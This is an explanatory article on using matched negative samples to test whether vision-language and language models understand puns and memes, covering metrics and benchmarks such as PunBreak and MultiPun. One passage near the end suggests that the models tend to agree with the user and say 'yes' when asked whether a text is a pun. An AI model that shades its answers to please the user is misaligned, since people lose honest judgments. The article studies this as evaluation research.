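# Adversarial negative samples in vision-language benchmarks: testing for comprehension rather than pattern matching

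## Why a test with only positive examples cannot show comprehension

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes in images and text together. People use VLMs to caption photographs, read charts and answer questions about pictures, and researchers have also tried them on jokes that depend on both a drawing and its caption. To compare models, researchers build benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with known answers. People then tend to treat a model's score as a measure of an ability, such as "spatial reasoning" or "humour".

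Adversarial negative samples help check whether a model that accepts positive examples understands them. A positive is a test item that has the property under test, such as a real pun or a caption that fits its picture. A matched negative, also called a hard negative or foil, is made from a positive by removing that property and changing as little else as possible, so that the result still reads well and looks right. If a model accepts a cartoon pun and also accepts the same cartoon without the double meaning, its first answer did not depend on the double meaning.

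For testing purposes, VLMs come in two forms. One form gives a single score for how well an image and a text match. The best-known example is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has one network for images and another for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers. Training on 400 million image-caption pairs from the web pulls an image's numbers towards those of its own caption and away from those of the other captions in the same batch (Bordes, Pang et al., 2024, *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling*). The other form connects an image encoder to a large language model and answers in words, so a user can ask "Is this a pun?" and read the reply.

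CLIP produces a match score, so getting a yes or no from it requires picking a cutoff or comparing the scores of two captions. A model that answers questions also has a cutoff, but it is harder to see because it shows only in how readily the model answers yes.

### From a score to an ability

We infer an ability from a test score, and the inference can be wrong. A test has what psychologists call construct validity if it measures the concept it is supposed to measure. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), researchers often report benchmark results as if they were general capabilities. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which compares how 56 benchmarks rank models, provides some evidence that this is a mistake. Two benchmarks with the same label, such as "reasoning", agreed about as well as two with different labels, so a benchmark's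 label is weak evidence of what it measures.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) takes two kinds of failure from the theory of psychological testing. A test can leave out part of the ability it is meant to measure (construct underrepresentation), or something unrelated to that ability can affect the score (construct irrelevance). A benchmark made only of positive examples fails in both ways. Knowing what a pun is surely includes knowing what isn't one, but a benchmark containing only puns never requires the model to reject anything. Any tendency to answer yes also raises the model's score, whatever the reason for it.

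### What "always yes" scores

If a test shows 100 cartoons that each contain a pun and asks whether each one does, a program that always answers "yes" without processing the images scores 100%, and so does a model that understands every pun. Adding another thousand cartoons with puns would not help tell the two apart.

Now add 200 cartoons with no pun. Four counts describe what any model does on the 300 items: true positives (TP, puns it accepts), false negatives (FN, puns it rejects), true negatives (TN, non-puns it rejects) and false positives (FP, non-puns it accepts). Write P for the number of positives and N for the number of negatives. Then:

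- True positive rate, also called recall: TPR = TP / P
- True negative rate: TNR = TN / N
- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (P + N)

The yes-printing program now has a TPR of 1, a TNR of 0 and an accuracy of 100/300, or 33%. On the original 100 cartoons, its TNR was undefined because there were no negatives. *The Dutch Draw* (van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues, 2022) lists TNR among the measures that are undefined in that case.

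Many papers report F1 instead of accuracy. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of the model's yeses that are right, by taking their harmonic mean:

- Precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

A model that always answers yes has a precision of 1/3 here and an F1 of 200/400 = 0.5. A reader who sees "F1 = 0.5" in a table could easily think the model half understands the task.

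The general formula is short. Let p be the share of positives among n items. Always yes gives TP = pn, FP = (1 − p)n and FN = 0, so

F1 = 2pn / (2pn + (1 − p)n) = 2p / (1 + p).

A model that labels every item positive gets an F1 score of 0.5 when a third of the items are positive, 0.67 when half are, 0.95 when nine in ten are, and 1 when all are. An F1 score therefore means little without knowing what share of the test items are positive.

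*Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) derives the best policy for a model that has no information about which items are positive. If the model marks c items as positive at random, and a items are positive, its expected F1 is 2cp/(a + c), where p is the fraction of items that are positive. This score rises with every extra yes, so tuning such a model for F1 leads it to answer yes to everything. On the 300 cartoons, a model that guesses by coin flip has an expected F1 of 0.4, while one that always answers yes gets 0.5.

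Accuracy has the opposite weakness on this test, since "always no" would score 67%. One remedy is Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that a model would reach by chance, given how often it answers yes:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e).

P_o is the model's accuracy, and P_e is its expected accuracy if the same numbers of yes and no answers were assigned to the items at random. For a model that always answers yes, both equal 1/3, so κ = 0. κ is also 0 for a model that always answers no. Kappa also reveals when a benchmark has only positive examples, because P_o and P_e are then equal for every model. κ is therefore 0 for good and poor models alike, except that it is undefined (0/0) for a model that always answers yes.

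### A habit of saying yes, or an inability to tell items apart

A model may have a low TNR because it cannot tell puns from non-puns, or because it tells them apart fairly well but still answers yes on weak evidence. These two causes need different fixes, and signal detection theory distinguishes them. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) describes the theory as a framework for judgments based on noisy, imperfect evidence, such as whether a faint stimulus was present.

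The picture behind it is simple enough. Each item produces some amount of evidence for "yes". Positives produce more on average, but the two groups overlap. The model answers yes whenever the evidence passes a threshold, which psychologists call the criterion. Let H be the rate of yeses on positives (the TPR) and F the rate of yeses on negatives (1 − TNR), and let z be the function that turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations. Then:

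- d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The first measure, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two groups. A value of 0 means no ability to tell them apart (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999, *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*). The second measure, c, locates the threshold. A c of 0 is neutral, and a negative c means a bias towards answering yes.

Here are results for four invented models on the same 300 cartoons. The lenient and strict models have the same d′ and differ only in their thresholds.

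| Model | Yes on 100 positives | Yes on 200 negatives | Accuracy | F1 | κ | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 100 | 200 | 33% | 0.50 | 0 | undefined | undefined |
| Yes to 95% of items, at random | 95 | 190 | 35% | 0.49 | 0 | 0 | −1.6 |
| Lenient | 93 | 62 | 77% | 0.73 | 0.55 | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| Strict | 69 | 13 | 85% | 0.76 | 0.65 | 2.0 | +0.5 |

The first column of numbers is all that a positive-only benchmark would report, and it ranks the four models in exactly the reverse order of their accuracy on the full set. (The d′ of always yes has no value because z runs off to infinity at a rate of 1. Researchers usually nudge such rates slightly before computing it.)

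This can happen in practice whenever positives are common. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) applies the theory to a VLM that judges whether damaged buildings are unsafe. It notes that on a test with many unsafe buildings, a laxer threshold for calling a building unsafe can raise recall, accuracy and even class-averaged F1 while discrimination stays the same or gets worse.

d′ is only as good as its assumptions, though. Stanislaw and Todorov give two: the evidence follows a normal distribution in both groups, and the spread is the same in both. Plain yes/no answers cannot test either one. Whether the scheme fits language models at all is also a fair thing to ask. *Represented but misread* (2026) checked this for language models that judge texts, by manipulating their bias and watching what moved. Mostly the threshold moved and the sensitivity did not, approximately as the theory assumes. The threshold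 also turned out to belong to the model and the prompt together, so a yes-bias measured under one wording of a question need not carry over to another.

### Why the negatives have to match

So a benchmark needs negatives. An easy way to get them is to pick them at random, for example by setting the 100 pun cartoons against 200 ordinary photographs. But a pun cartoon differs from a holiday photo in many ways, nearly all of them unrelated to puns. A model could score perfectly by answering yes to anything drawn in ink with a caption under it. A cue like this, which predicts the right answer without requiring the ability under test, is called a shortcut.

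*How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (Rayeed, Ma and colleagues, November 2026) shows how much the choice of negatives can matter for current models. In this benchmark, 18 open-weight VLMs judged whether two photographs showed the same individual animal. Half the pairs did, so always answering yes would score 50%. In the easy version, pairs of the same animal were near-identical shots, often taken seconds apart, and pairs of different animals looked nothing alike. In the random version, the researchers drew the pairs without regard to appearance. On photographs of zebras, the models' average d′ was 1.35 on easy pairs and 0.39 on random ones. The easy version alone would have suggested that these models were fairly good at recognising individual zebras.

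In the hard version, the different animals were lookalikes, close in pose, lighting and background, and the two photos of the same animal were as unlike each other as the catalogue allowed. Of the 18 models, 17 had a negative d′, meaning they called lookalikes the same animal more often than they did two photos of one animal. They also leaned further towards answering yes as the pairs got harder. Guessing would give a d′ of zero, so the negative scores are strong evidence that the models relied on resemblance, which was misleading in these pairs. The scores are weaker evidence that the models cannot see stripes at all, because a model that used resemblance a lot and markings a little could also score below zero. MegaDescriptor, a system built to re-identify animals, did no better on the hard pairs (−0.97).

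Matching has a milder aim than this reversal. It keeps the resemblance equal across positives and negatives, so that resemblance does not help predict the label. As in a controlled experiment, only one thing differs, which is the mechanism, the feature that makes an item positive.

### Where matched negatives came from

The idea reached vision-language research through visual question answering (VQA), where a model answers free-form questions about a picture. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, found that the leading VQA dataset unintentionally had mostly positive examples for one type of question. For questions starting "Do you see a…", answering "yes" without reading the rest or looking at the image scored 87%. This happened because the question writers could see the picture as they wrote, and people mostly ask whether there is a clock tower when there is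 one.

Balancing yes and no answers across the whole dataset would still have let a model guess from the first few words of a question, because the answer to "Is there a clock…" was yes 98% of the time and the answer to "Is the man standing…" was no 69% of the time. Goyal and colleagues balanced each question separately. A worker saw the question, its answer and the 24 images most similar to the original, and picked one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten other workers then answered the question for the new image. The resulting dataset, VQA v2, had about 1.1 million image-question pairs but was not fully balanced. Workers found no suitable image for 22% of questions, and in about 9% of cases the most common new answer was the same as the old one. Even so, the best model at the time, trained on the old dataset, dropped from 60.4% to 54.2% accuracy when tested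 on the balanced one.

A forerunner, *Yin and Yang* (2015), describes pairs of clip-art scenes with opposite answers to the same question and compares clip art with photographs. Clip art allows very fine changes, whereas two real photographs usually differ more coarsely, which makes them easier to tell apart.

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, turned the practice into a general method. Experts take an item from an existing test and make small edits that typically change the right answer. The item and its edited versions form a contrast set, and a model counts as consistent on that set only if it gets all of them right. One of their ten datasets used images. The model sees two photographs and a sentence and decides whether the sentence is true. In one example, the sentence says that two chow dogs, alike in colour and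 pose, face each other in one of the photographs. Changing "dogs" to "cats" or "two" to "three" makes it false. The model they tested, LXMERT, scored 76.4% on the original test and 61.1% on the edited items, and was consistent on only 30.1% of the sets. To check whether the edited items were just harder or more confusing, the researchers took the test themselves on four of the text datasets, with nobody answering items they had written. They did about as well on the edited items as on the originals for three of the datasets, and dropped by about seven points on the fourth.

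The word "adversarial" causes some confusion here. In much of machine learning, an adversarial example is an input that someone altered to make the model change its answer even though the right answer stays the same. Gardner and colleagues point out that a contrast set is nearly the opposite, since the right answer changes and the test is whether the model's answer changes too.

*The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to pictures with words on them. One example puts the line "love the way you smell today" over a photo of a skunk. Neither part is mean alone, and replacing the skunk with roses or changing the words to "skunks have a very particular smell" makes the meme harmless. The paper calls such a swap a benign confounder, and requires it to be the smallest replacement of image or text that makes a hateful meme harmless. In the test set, 40%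 of the memes were hateful only through the combination of image and text, and another 40% were confounders, half with a new image and half with a new text. Trained annotators got 84.7% right, compared with about 69% for the best model of 2020 and 63% for a model that read only the text.

These negatives introduced a shortcut of their own. *Detecting Hate Speech in Multi-modal Memes* (2020) reports that most of the hateful memes were made harmless just by replacing their text with a description of the picture. A model could therefore learn to label a meme harmless whenever its text plainly describes the image. CLIP-style training teaches models to recognize such matches, so a model could use this shortcut without understanding what makes a meme cruel.

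### What comprehension can mean in a test

A test records only answers, so it can measure comprehension only by whether the answer changes when the mechanism changes and stays the same when it does not. With the skunk meme, replacing the skunk with roses should flip the answer, but using another photo of a skunk or rewording the text to something like "you smell lovely today" should not. An item altered without changing its meaning is a hard positive. A test needs hard positives as well as matched negatives because a model that rejected anything that looked edited would pass every matched negative and fail the hard positives.

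*Yin and Yang* treats correct, differing answers to subtly different scenes as a demonstration of visual understanding, which seems too generous. Gardner and colleagues are more careful about their own method, and say that contrast sets have only negative predictive power. Failing a contrast set shows that the model's decision boundary is wrong, while passing shows only that the boundary is correct around the examples in the set.

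*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason why people accept a short exam as proof that a student understands something, and that reason bears directly on positive-only tests. The paper treats an interpretation of a concept as a function f that marks each possible example as valid (1) or invalid (0), with f* as the correct one. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku runs 5-8-5, for example, will get all their haikus wrong in the same way. An examiner can therefore choose a small set of questions, called a keystone, that nobody with any of the usual human misunderstandings could answer entirely correctly. A person who passes the keystone must then have the correct interpretation, f = f*.

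The argument assumes that the list of misunderstandings covers models as well as people. If models can go wrong in ways that people do not, a model may pass the keystone and still have the concept wrong, which Mancoridis and colleagues call potemkin understanding. In their terms, "always yes" is the interpretation f(x) = 1 for every x. It agrees with f*, the correct interpretation, on every positive, so no number of positives can rule it out. An examiner might reasonably assume that no honest student would follow such a rule, but cannot assume the same of a model without testing it on negatives.

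The researchers also looked for potemkins directly, in seven language models and 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they failed on 40% of requests to write an example of it and 40% of requests to edit one. The potemkin rate for sorting true examples from false ones was 0.55 on a scale where 1 is chance, or roughly 28% wrong answers. When the keystone also required a model to sort a few examples correctly, its later answers were only modestly better.

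The models tested were from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, well behind those of late 2026, so the rates are a poor guide to current systems. Mancoridis and colleagues also argue that people who understood the concepts would not make these mistakes, but they support this with examples of the errors and did not give people the same test. The formal argument does not depend on the rates or on the comparison with people.

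## Written puns with the key word replaced

Replacing one word is often enough to ruin a written pun, so puns are convenient for making matched negatives. *Pun Unintended* (Zangari and Marcuzzo, 2025) used puns altered this way to test seven large language models on text alone.

A pun can be described by the word that appears in the text (the pun word), the word it brings to mind (the alternative word), and the sense of each. In "I bought a boat because it was for sail", the pun word is "sail" and the alternative word is "sale", which sounds the same. In "I was wondering why the ball was getting bigger; then it hit me", both words are "hit", which can mean either that the ball struck the speaker or that the speaker realized why. The rest of the sentence has to support both senses. In the first example, "boat" fits "sail" and "bought" fits "sale".

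### Stock phrasing in the older data

Most earlier work on puns used a dataset from SemEval-2017, a competition for language-processing systems. In *A good pun is its own reword* (2024), Xu, Yuan and colleagues cleaned up the dataset and noted that its non-puns are mostly proverbs and jokes without wordplay, such as "A man's home is his castle". Zangari and Marcuzzo made further corrections and called the result PunEval. Its test split has 773 puns and 568 non-puns.

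These non-puns are not altered versions of the puns, so the two groups differ in wording as well as in wordplay. Zangari and Marcuzzo trained a simple statistical classifier on short runs of words to find the phrases that most strongly indicated a pun. They chose six patterns, including "Old … never die, they just …" (as in "Old bankers never die, they just lose interest") and "I used to … but …". In the test split, 173 items contain one of the six, and 171 of those are puns. But these items make up only about 13% of the test, and leaving them out lowered the language models' F1 by just 2 to 3 points.

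The stock phrases are probably not the only shortcut in PunEval. The researchers also trained RoBERTa, a much smaller language model from 2019, to sort puns from non-puns using PunEval's training split. It scored an F1 of 92.5 on the test split, about the same as GPT-4o's best result (93.0), even though no pun word or alternative word from the training split appeared in the test split. On two other sets, where the non-puns were made by editing puns, RoBERTa scored 64.0 and 65.7. Half the items in those sets are puns, so labeling every item a pun would have scored 66.7.

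A plot of RoBERTa's internal representations supports the same conclusion. Before any training on puns, the model separated many PunEval puns from the non-puns, and some of the clusters consisted of sentences built on the same template. The edited non-puns were mixed in with their originals.

For NAP, one of the two harder sets, the researchers gathered or wrote 128 puns, had a language model rewrite each as a non-pun, and checked the results by hand. The other set has 632 puns and 632 edited versions from JOKER, a series of competitions on wordplay. Ermakova, Miller and colleagues (2023) explain in *Overview of JOKER* that they made the smallest edits they could, usually replacing one word, though not always the pun word. They wanted to remove the differences in length, vocabulary and style that classifiers could have used to tell puns from non-puns in older datasets.

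Systems that had relied on such differences, or had nothing else to go on, did poorly in their 2023 competition. About a quarter of the English test items were puns, so always answering yes gave an F1 of 40.5. Of the 39 English entries listed, 26 scored within two points of that, including three that accepted every item. The best entry reached 53.6. Most of these entries were small models or word-counting classifiers. The seven language models in *Pun Unintended*, which date from 2024 and early 2025, did much better on the harder sets, with F1 scores between 75 and 87 under their best prompts.

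### The same phrasing with and without a pun

Zangari and Marcuzzo built PunnyPattern to see whether stock phrasing also misled the language models. It has 1,200 items, with 100 puns and 100 non-puns for each of the six patterns. One pun reads "I used to be a comedian, but my life became a joke", and the matching non-pun ends in "chaotic" instead of "a joke".

Precision was 15 to 21 points lower on PunnyPattern than on PunEval, depending on the model, while recall was higher for every model. The smaller share of puns in PunnyPattern (50%, compared with 58% in PunEval) would lower precision by only about four points. The published accuracy and recall imply that GPT-4o rejected 98% of the non-puns in PunEval and 75% of those in PunnyPattern. For DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, this true negative rate fell from 77% to 55%.

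All the models produced many false positives on the patterns "Old … never die", "I used to" and "Doctor, Doctor", but few on sentences starting with "When the". That opening is common in ordinary writing, which may be why the models did not treat it as a sign of a joke.

### Four ways to ruin a pun

PunnyPattern varies the wordplay inside a familiar frame. PunBreak, the other new dataset, takes existing puns and replaces only the pun word. The researchers picked 200 puns, half of them based on sound and half on double meanings, and made four replacements for each:

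| Version | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Original pun | Long fairy tales have a tendency to dragon (drag on). |
| Synonym of the pun word | Long fairy tales have a tendency to wyvern. |
| Synonym of the alternative word | Long fairy tales have a tendency to prolong. |
| Sound-alike | Long fairy tales have a tendency to brag gone. |
| Random word | Long fairy tales have a tendency to tick. |

Replacing "dragon" with "wyvern" keeps the link to fairy tales but loses the sound of "drag on". "Prolong" keeps the idea of going on too long but loses the reference to a dragon. "Brag gone" keeps most of the sound but makes no sense in the sentence, and "tick" keeps neither the sound nor the meaning. The researchers added 100 random sentences with no pun as a control, for a total of 1,100 items.

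The table below gives the share of real puns each model accepted and the share of each kind of non-pun it rejected, with the prompt that worked best for that model.

| Model | Real puns accepted | Sound-alike rejected | Synonym of pun word rejected | Synonym of alternative word rejected | Random word rejected | Random sentence rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 33% | 37% | 59% | 58% | 99% |
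| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 91% | 23% | 35% | 52% | 49% | 94% |
| Mistral 3 (24B) | 89% | 37% | 29% | 44% | 53% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5 (72B) | 93% | 19% | 26% | 41% | 33% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 11% | 26% | 35% | 42% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled (70B) | 96% | 10% | 29% | 39% | 34% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 97% | 12% | 18% | 25% | 22% | 89% |

On the 200 puns and 200 sound-alikes, GPT-4o scores 63% and DeepSeek-R1 scores 55%, where always answering yes would score 50%. If the 100 random sentences replaced the sound-alikes, each model would score about 95% with the same answers to the puns. A reader who saw only those higher scores could reasonably conclude that both models recognise puns, because the scores would not show that a model can reject a random sentence just for not looking like a joke.

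The control shows that these models were not accepting everything, but this result depends on the prompt. When the prompt gave no definition of a pun and no examples, Qwen2.5 rejected only 59% of the random sentences.

Every model in the table accepted real puns more often than any kind of ruined pun. GPT-4o accepted 93% of the real puns and 53% of the ruined ones (a d′ of about 1.4), so it could tell them apart to some extent. Cardiff University's *Why the long interface?* (2025), a press release about the study, therefore goes too far when it quotes one of the researchers calling the models' understanding of puns "just an illusion". It is also misleading when it says that success rates can fall as low as 20%, "much worse" than the 50% expected from guessing. Scores that low come from counting the ruined puns alone, and a model that always answers yes would get 0% on those.

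A small change to the prompt also shifted GPT-4o's threshold for calling a text a pun. Under its best prompt, GPT-4o had to name the pun word and the alternative word whenever it answered yes, and it rejected 47% of the ruined puns. Under a similar prompt that did not ask for the words, it rejected only 23% of them and accepted 97% of the real puns. In signal detection terms, requiring the words raised d′ from about 1.2 to 1.4 and moved c from about −1.3 to −0.8. The requirement mainly made GPT-4o stricter, and it improved the model's ability to tell puns from non-puns only slightly.

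### What the models gave as reasons

For a closer look at the errors, Zangari and Marcuzzo had the models name both words and both senses. They drew 80 wrongly accepted items from each of three models and hired five native English speakers to answer questions about each explanation. These are the faults they found, with some explanations having more than one:

| Fault in the explanation | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
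|---|---|---|---|
| The sentence does not support a claimed sense | 66 | 49 | 50 |
| The two words do not sound or look alike | 50 | 39 | 27 |
| A word does not have the meaning given | 9 | 17 | 8 |
| The two senses are nearly the same | 2 | 3 | 2 |

For the wyvern sentence, one model claimed a play on "wyvern" and "wizen", meaning to shrivel. Both definitions were right, but the annotators saw no resemblance between the words, and nothing in the sentence has to do with shrivelling. GPT-4o accepted "Those who make magnets can be quite charming" as a pun because "charming" can also mean using magic. The models usually knew what the words meant, but more often misjudged whether the sentence gave any reason to think of the second meaning.

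These explanations are weaker evidence about how a model reached its answer, because the required format had GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 write "yes" before the words and senses that explained it. An invented link to "wizen" may only show what a model writes when it has to explain a "yes". The coding was also somewhat subjective. In a pilot round, the annotators' agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss's kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.41.

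The researchers also checked explanations for real puns. When GPT-4o correctly accepted a pun, it got an average of 1.5 to 1.8 of the two words right, depending on the dataset. Some of its correct answers therefore came with the wrong reason, but they still count fully toward its true positive rate.

### Why a ruined pun might still pass

Zangari and Marcuzzo suggest that the models may be recovering the original pun and judging that instead of the altered sentence. Some of the explanations fit this well. Given "German sausage jokes are just the sausage", GPT-4o named "the wurst" as the alternative word, which does not appear in the sentence. Another item is a question about whether a computer-literate dog's bark would be worse than "his octet". An octet is a group of eight bits, usually called a byte, and DeepSeek-R1 answered with "octet" and "bite".

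The scores also fit the idea that models repair puns. Replacements that point back to the original should then fool them most, and for six of the seven models, sound-alikes were the hardest to reject, followed by synonyms of the pun word. But repair can't explain everything, because GPT-4o also accepted 42% of the sentences with a random word, which gives much less help in recovering the original. Repair also doesn't explain "wizen", which was a new invention with no connection to "drag on".

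Models can reasonably repair the altered phrase, but they are wrong to accept the botched version as a pun. A person who reads "brag gone" might well hear "drag on" behind it and conclude that someone had botched a joke.

The researchers also suspect that the models tend to agree with the user, a habit that training on human preferences can encourage. A model asked whether a text contains a pun would then tend to say yes. They did not test this, but Xu and colleagues had run a similar test on earlier models, wording the same question to favour either "pun" or "non-pun". On puns with a double meaning, the wording that favoured "non-pun" raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's true negative rate from 22% to 73%, but GPT-4-Turbo's only from 63% to 68%. Agreement with the wording therefore mattered a great deal for some models but explains few of GPT-4-Turbo's errors. It also doesn't explain why GPT-4o rejected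 99% of the random sentences in PunBreak, unless the habit only appears when a sentence already resembles a joke.

Finally, they suggest that the models represent sound poorly. Language models process text in tokens, often whole words or large parts of words, so their input does not directly show the spelling or sound within each token. *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models* (2026) found that models encode some information about sound, but imperfectly. Splitting words into smaller pieces with slashes made it easier to tell from a model's internal states whether the words rhymed.

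Su, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PunGraph*, found the same weakness with puns. They gave Qwen2.5-7B a sentence and its pun word and asked for the alternative word. Many of its wrong answers sounded little like the pun word. Offering candidates from a pronunciation dictionary raised its F1 from 37 to 59 on the SemEval puns that depend on sound, and that of Llama 4 Maverick, a larger model, from 74 to 83. These figures probably overstate the benefit, because the researchers offered candidates only for items the model had first got wrong. Their data contains only puns, including a new set of 5,730, so it cannot show whether better information about sound would help a model reject a pun ruined by replacing its key word.

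A poor grasp of how words sound would explain why models pair "wyvern" with "wizen" in their explanations. It explains less well the most common fault, which is proposing a sense that the sentence does not support, or faults with double-meaning puns, which have no two sounds to compare. Xu and colleagues found no clear difference in how well models recognised sound-based and double-meaning puns.

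### Could the labels be at fault?

The dataset's labels are open to dispute. Zangari and Marcuzzo say that language experts have not fully validated their new datasets, and that some edits may have created accidental puns. After the pilot, they added two questions about this for annotators, but dropped the questions from the final study because the answers were inconsistent. Sound-alikes are the most doubtful category, since some readers may count a bad pun as a pun. Most models also scored lowest on this category.

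Still, many of the labels would have to be wrong to explain the results. GPT-4o accepted about 135 of the 200 sound-alikes, and nearly all 135 would have to be real puns for it to have done as well as it did on random sentences. PunBreak did not give people the same test.

Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2025) tested people as well as models in *What do you call a dog that is incontrovertibly true?* The answer to the title question is "dogma", and they wrote 350 puns of this form, excluding any they found online. To ruin a pun, they replaced the subject of the question with a related or unrelated word, such as "pet" or "bus" for "cat", so that the answer no longer began with the subject. Humans rejected 90.9% of the ruined puns, GPT-4o rejected 16.2%, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini rejected 4.7%. Yet o3-mini could evidently work out this kind of wordplay, because when asked for the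 missing answer to a real pun, it was right 93.9% of the time, compared with 85.7% for humans.

Puns circulate widely online, and Zangari and Marcuzzo acknowledge that the models had probably seen many of theirs in training. Remembering the original pun would make it easier for a model to restore the replaced word, so PunBreak may partly measure the influence of familiar jokes. Memory of the exact joke is less likely to explain errors on the puns that Cocchieri and colleagues had just written.

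Research from 2026 suggests that the tendency persists in models newer than those in these two studies, although it does not rerun PunBreak. *Puns Lost in Translation* (2026) used language models to judge whether French translations of English puns still contained wordplay, and the models answered yes much more often than human judges did. One explanation in the paper is that the models inferred from the English pun that the translation had one too, which would be similar to repair. *I See What You Did There* (2026) used the image-and-caption version of the test and found that newer models, including GPT-5.1, still accepted most non-puns.

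## How the MultiPun benchmark builds and checks its non-puns

A cartoon of two pears holding hands, with the caption "We make a great pear", is a pun that needs both the word and the drawing. "Pear" names the fruit and sounds like "pair", and the drawing shows the two pears as a pair. MultiPun, the benchmark introduced in *I See What You Did There*, has 445 cartoons like this one and 890 non-puns made by altering them. According to the paper, a shortage of rigorous benchmarks had kept researchers from systematically studying whether vision-language models understand such puns.

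Others had similar worries about tests of visual humour. *PunchBench* (2024) argues that earlier tests overlooked shortcuts in the captions, and adds captions that keep or reverse the original meaning. The survey *Computational Humor with Multimodal LLMs* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists evaluation that allows shortcuts among the main barriers to progress.

### Two earlier sets of picture puns

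The complaint about missing non-puns fits one of MultiPun's predecessors much better than the other. In *Can visual language models resolve textual ambiguity with visual cues?*, Chung, Lim and colleagues (2024) took 1,000 written puns from the SemEval data and used an image generator to illustrate both meanings of each in one picture. Their benchmark, UNPIE, contains no non-puns because none of its tasks requires deciding whether something is a pun. The model has to find the pun phrase in a sentence, translate the sentence to fit a picture of one of its meanings, or reconstruct the English pun from a translation.

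UNPIE does have two useful controls. Chung and colleagues also tested models without the picture on the task of finding the pun phrase. From the text alone, GPT-4 found the phrase in 95.4% of double-meaning puns and 92.0% of sound-based ones, and seeing the picture added only about two points. They had expected strong models to manage this task without the picture. The translation task pairs each sentence with two pictures that call for different translations, so a model that ignores the picture can only guess which translation is right.

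The other predecessor, *PUNMEMECN* (Xu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), collected 653 Chinese pun memes from social media and paired each with two non-puns, one with a similar picture and one with a similar caption. One pun meme shows a sweating burger with a caption that says "eat burger and feel stuffed" but sounds the same as a common phrase for making trouble after eating too much. One of its non-puns also shows a burger, and the other has a caption with the same "making trouble" meaning.

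The results were much like those for written puns. When it saw only the images, MiniCPM-V-2.6, a small open model, accepted 99.8% of the pun memes and rejected 0.1% of the non-puns. Its F1 was 0.499, compared with 0.5 for always answering yes. GPT-4o accepted 98.6% of the puns and rejected 35.7% of the non-puns. On a random sample, three people who had not worked on the dataset accepted 94% of the puns and rejected 95% of the non-puns.

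PunMemeCN's weakness is that its non-puns are memes found by searching, so they can differ from the puns in many ways besides wordplay. A training experiment suggests this matters. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 500 of the 653 groups, with written explanations of the jokes, and tested it on the rest. It accepted 71% of the puns and rejected 96% of the non-puns, yet the researchers report that their trained models still could not analyse most sound-based puns. Some of the correct answers were probably on double-meaning puns, which are easier, but the model may also have learned what pun memes tend to look like.

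MultiPun was therefore not the first picture-pun benchmark with matched negatives. Its contribution is to make them by editing the puns themselves, which gives much more control over how each negative differs from its pun.

### From a pair of words to a cartoon

The researchers started with words instead of jokes. For homophonic puns, which depend on words that sound alike, they used the CMU Pronouncing Dictionary to find pairs such as "pear" and "pair". For homographic puns, which use one spelling with two meanings, they searched WordNet, a database of English word senses, for words like "fan".

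The researchers then filtered out rare words using the Zipf scale, the base-10 logarithm of how often a word occurs per billion words. Both words of a homophonic pair had to score above 3.0, or about once per million words. For homographic puns the threshold was 3.8, or about six times per million, so that people would be likely to recognise both meanings. The puns also had to be drawable, so the researchers used WordNet's broad noun categories to keep animals, man-made objects, foods, plants and a few others, and dropped categories such as feelings, quantities and times.

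Next, a language model received the two words with their definitions, or the one word with its two definitions. It wrote an image description, a caption and an explanation of the joke. It was instructed to show an object from one meaning acting out the other, and an image generator drew the scene. The results include a chess knight in bed wearing a nightcap ("Good knight"), a wooden plank with a bored face ("I'm so board") and an electric fan cheering in a stadium ("I'm your biggest fan").

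To remove near-duplicates, the researchers turned the explanation of each joke into a list of numbers, e, that represents its meaning. The distance between two jokes i and j is one minus the cosine of the angle between their lists:

D_ij = 1 − (e_i · e_j) / (‖e_i‖ ‖e_j‖).

The procedure finds the two jokes with the closest explanations and adds up the distances from each to all the jokes still in the set. It deletes the one with the smaller total, since that joke is more like the rest, and repeats this until the set reaches the planned size. This keeps the same joke from appearing twice, but it doesn't check for repeated caption formats or drawing styles, because it compares only the explanations.

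### Two ways to remove the pun

Each pun has two altered versions, and a language model wrote the changes for both. Here is the example from the instructions it received:

| Version | Picture | Caption |
|---|---|---|
| Original pun | Two pears holding hands | We make a great pear. |
| Explicative substitution | Two pears holding hands | We make a great romantic couple. |
| Random substitution | Two bananas holding hands | We make a great banana. |

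Explicative substitution replaces the pun word with a plain statement of the hidden meaning. The new caption can't contain "pear" or "pair", so no word in it links the fruit to the couple. Random substitution keeps the action but replaces the object with an unrelated one in both the picture and the caption. The bananas that replace the pears still behave like a couple, but "banana" doesn't sound like a word that would complete the joke.

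MultiPun contains 445 puns (194 homophonic and 251 homographic) and 445 examples of each of the two kinds of non-pun, for 1,335 items in total. Since one third of the items are puns, a model that always answers yes gets an F1 of 0.5.

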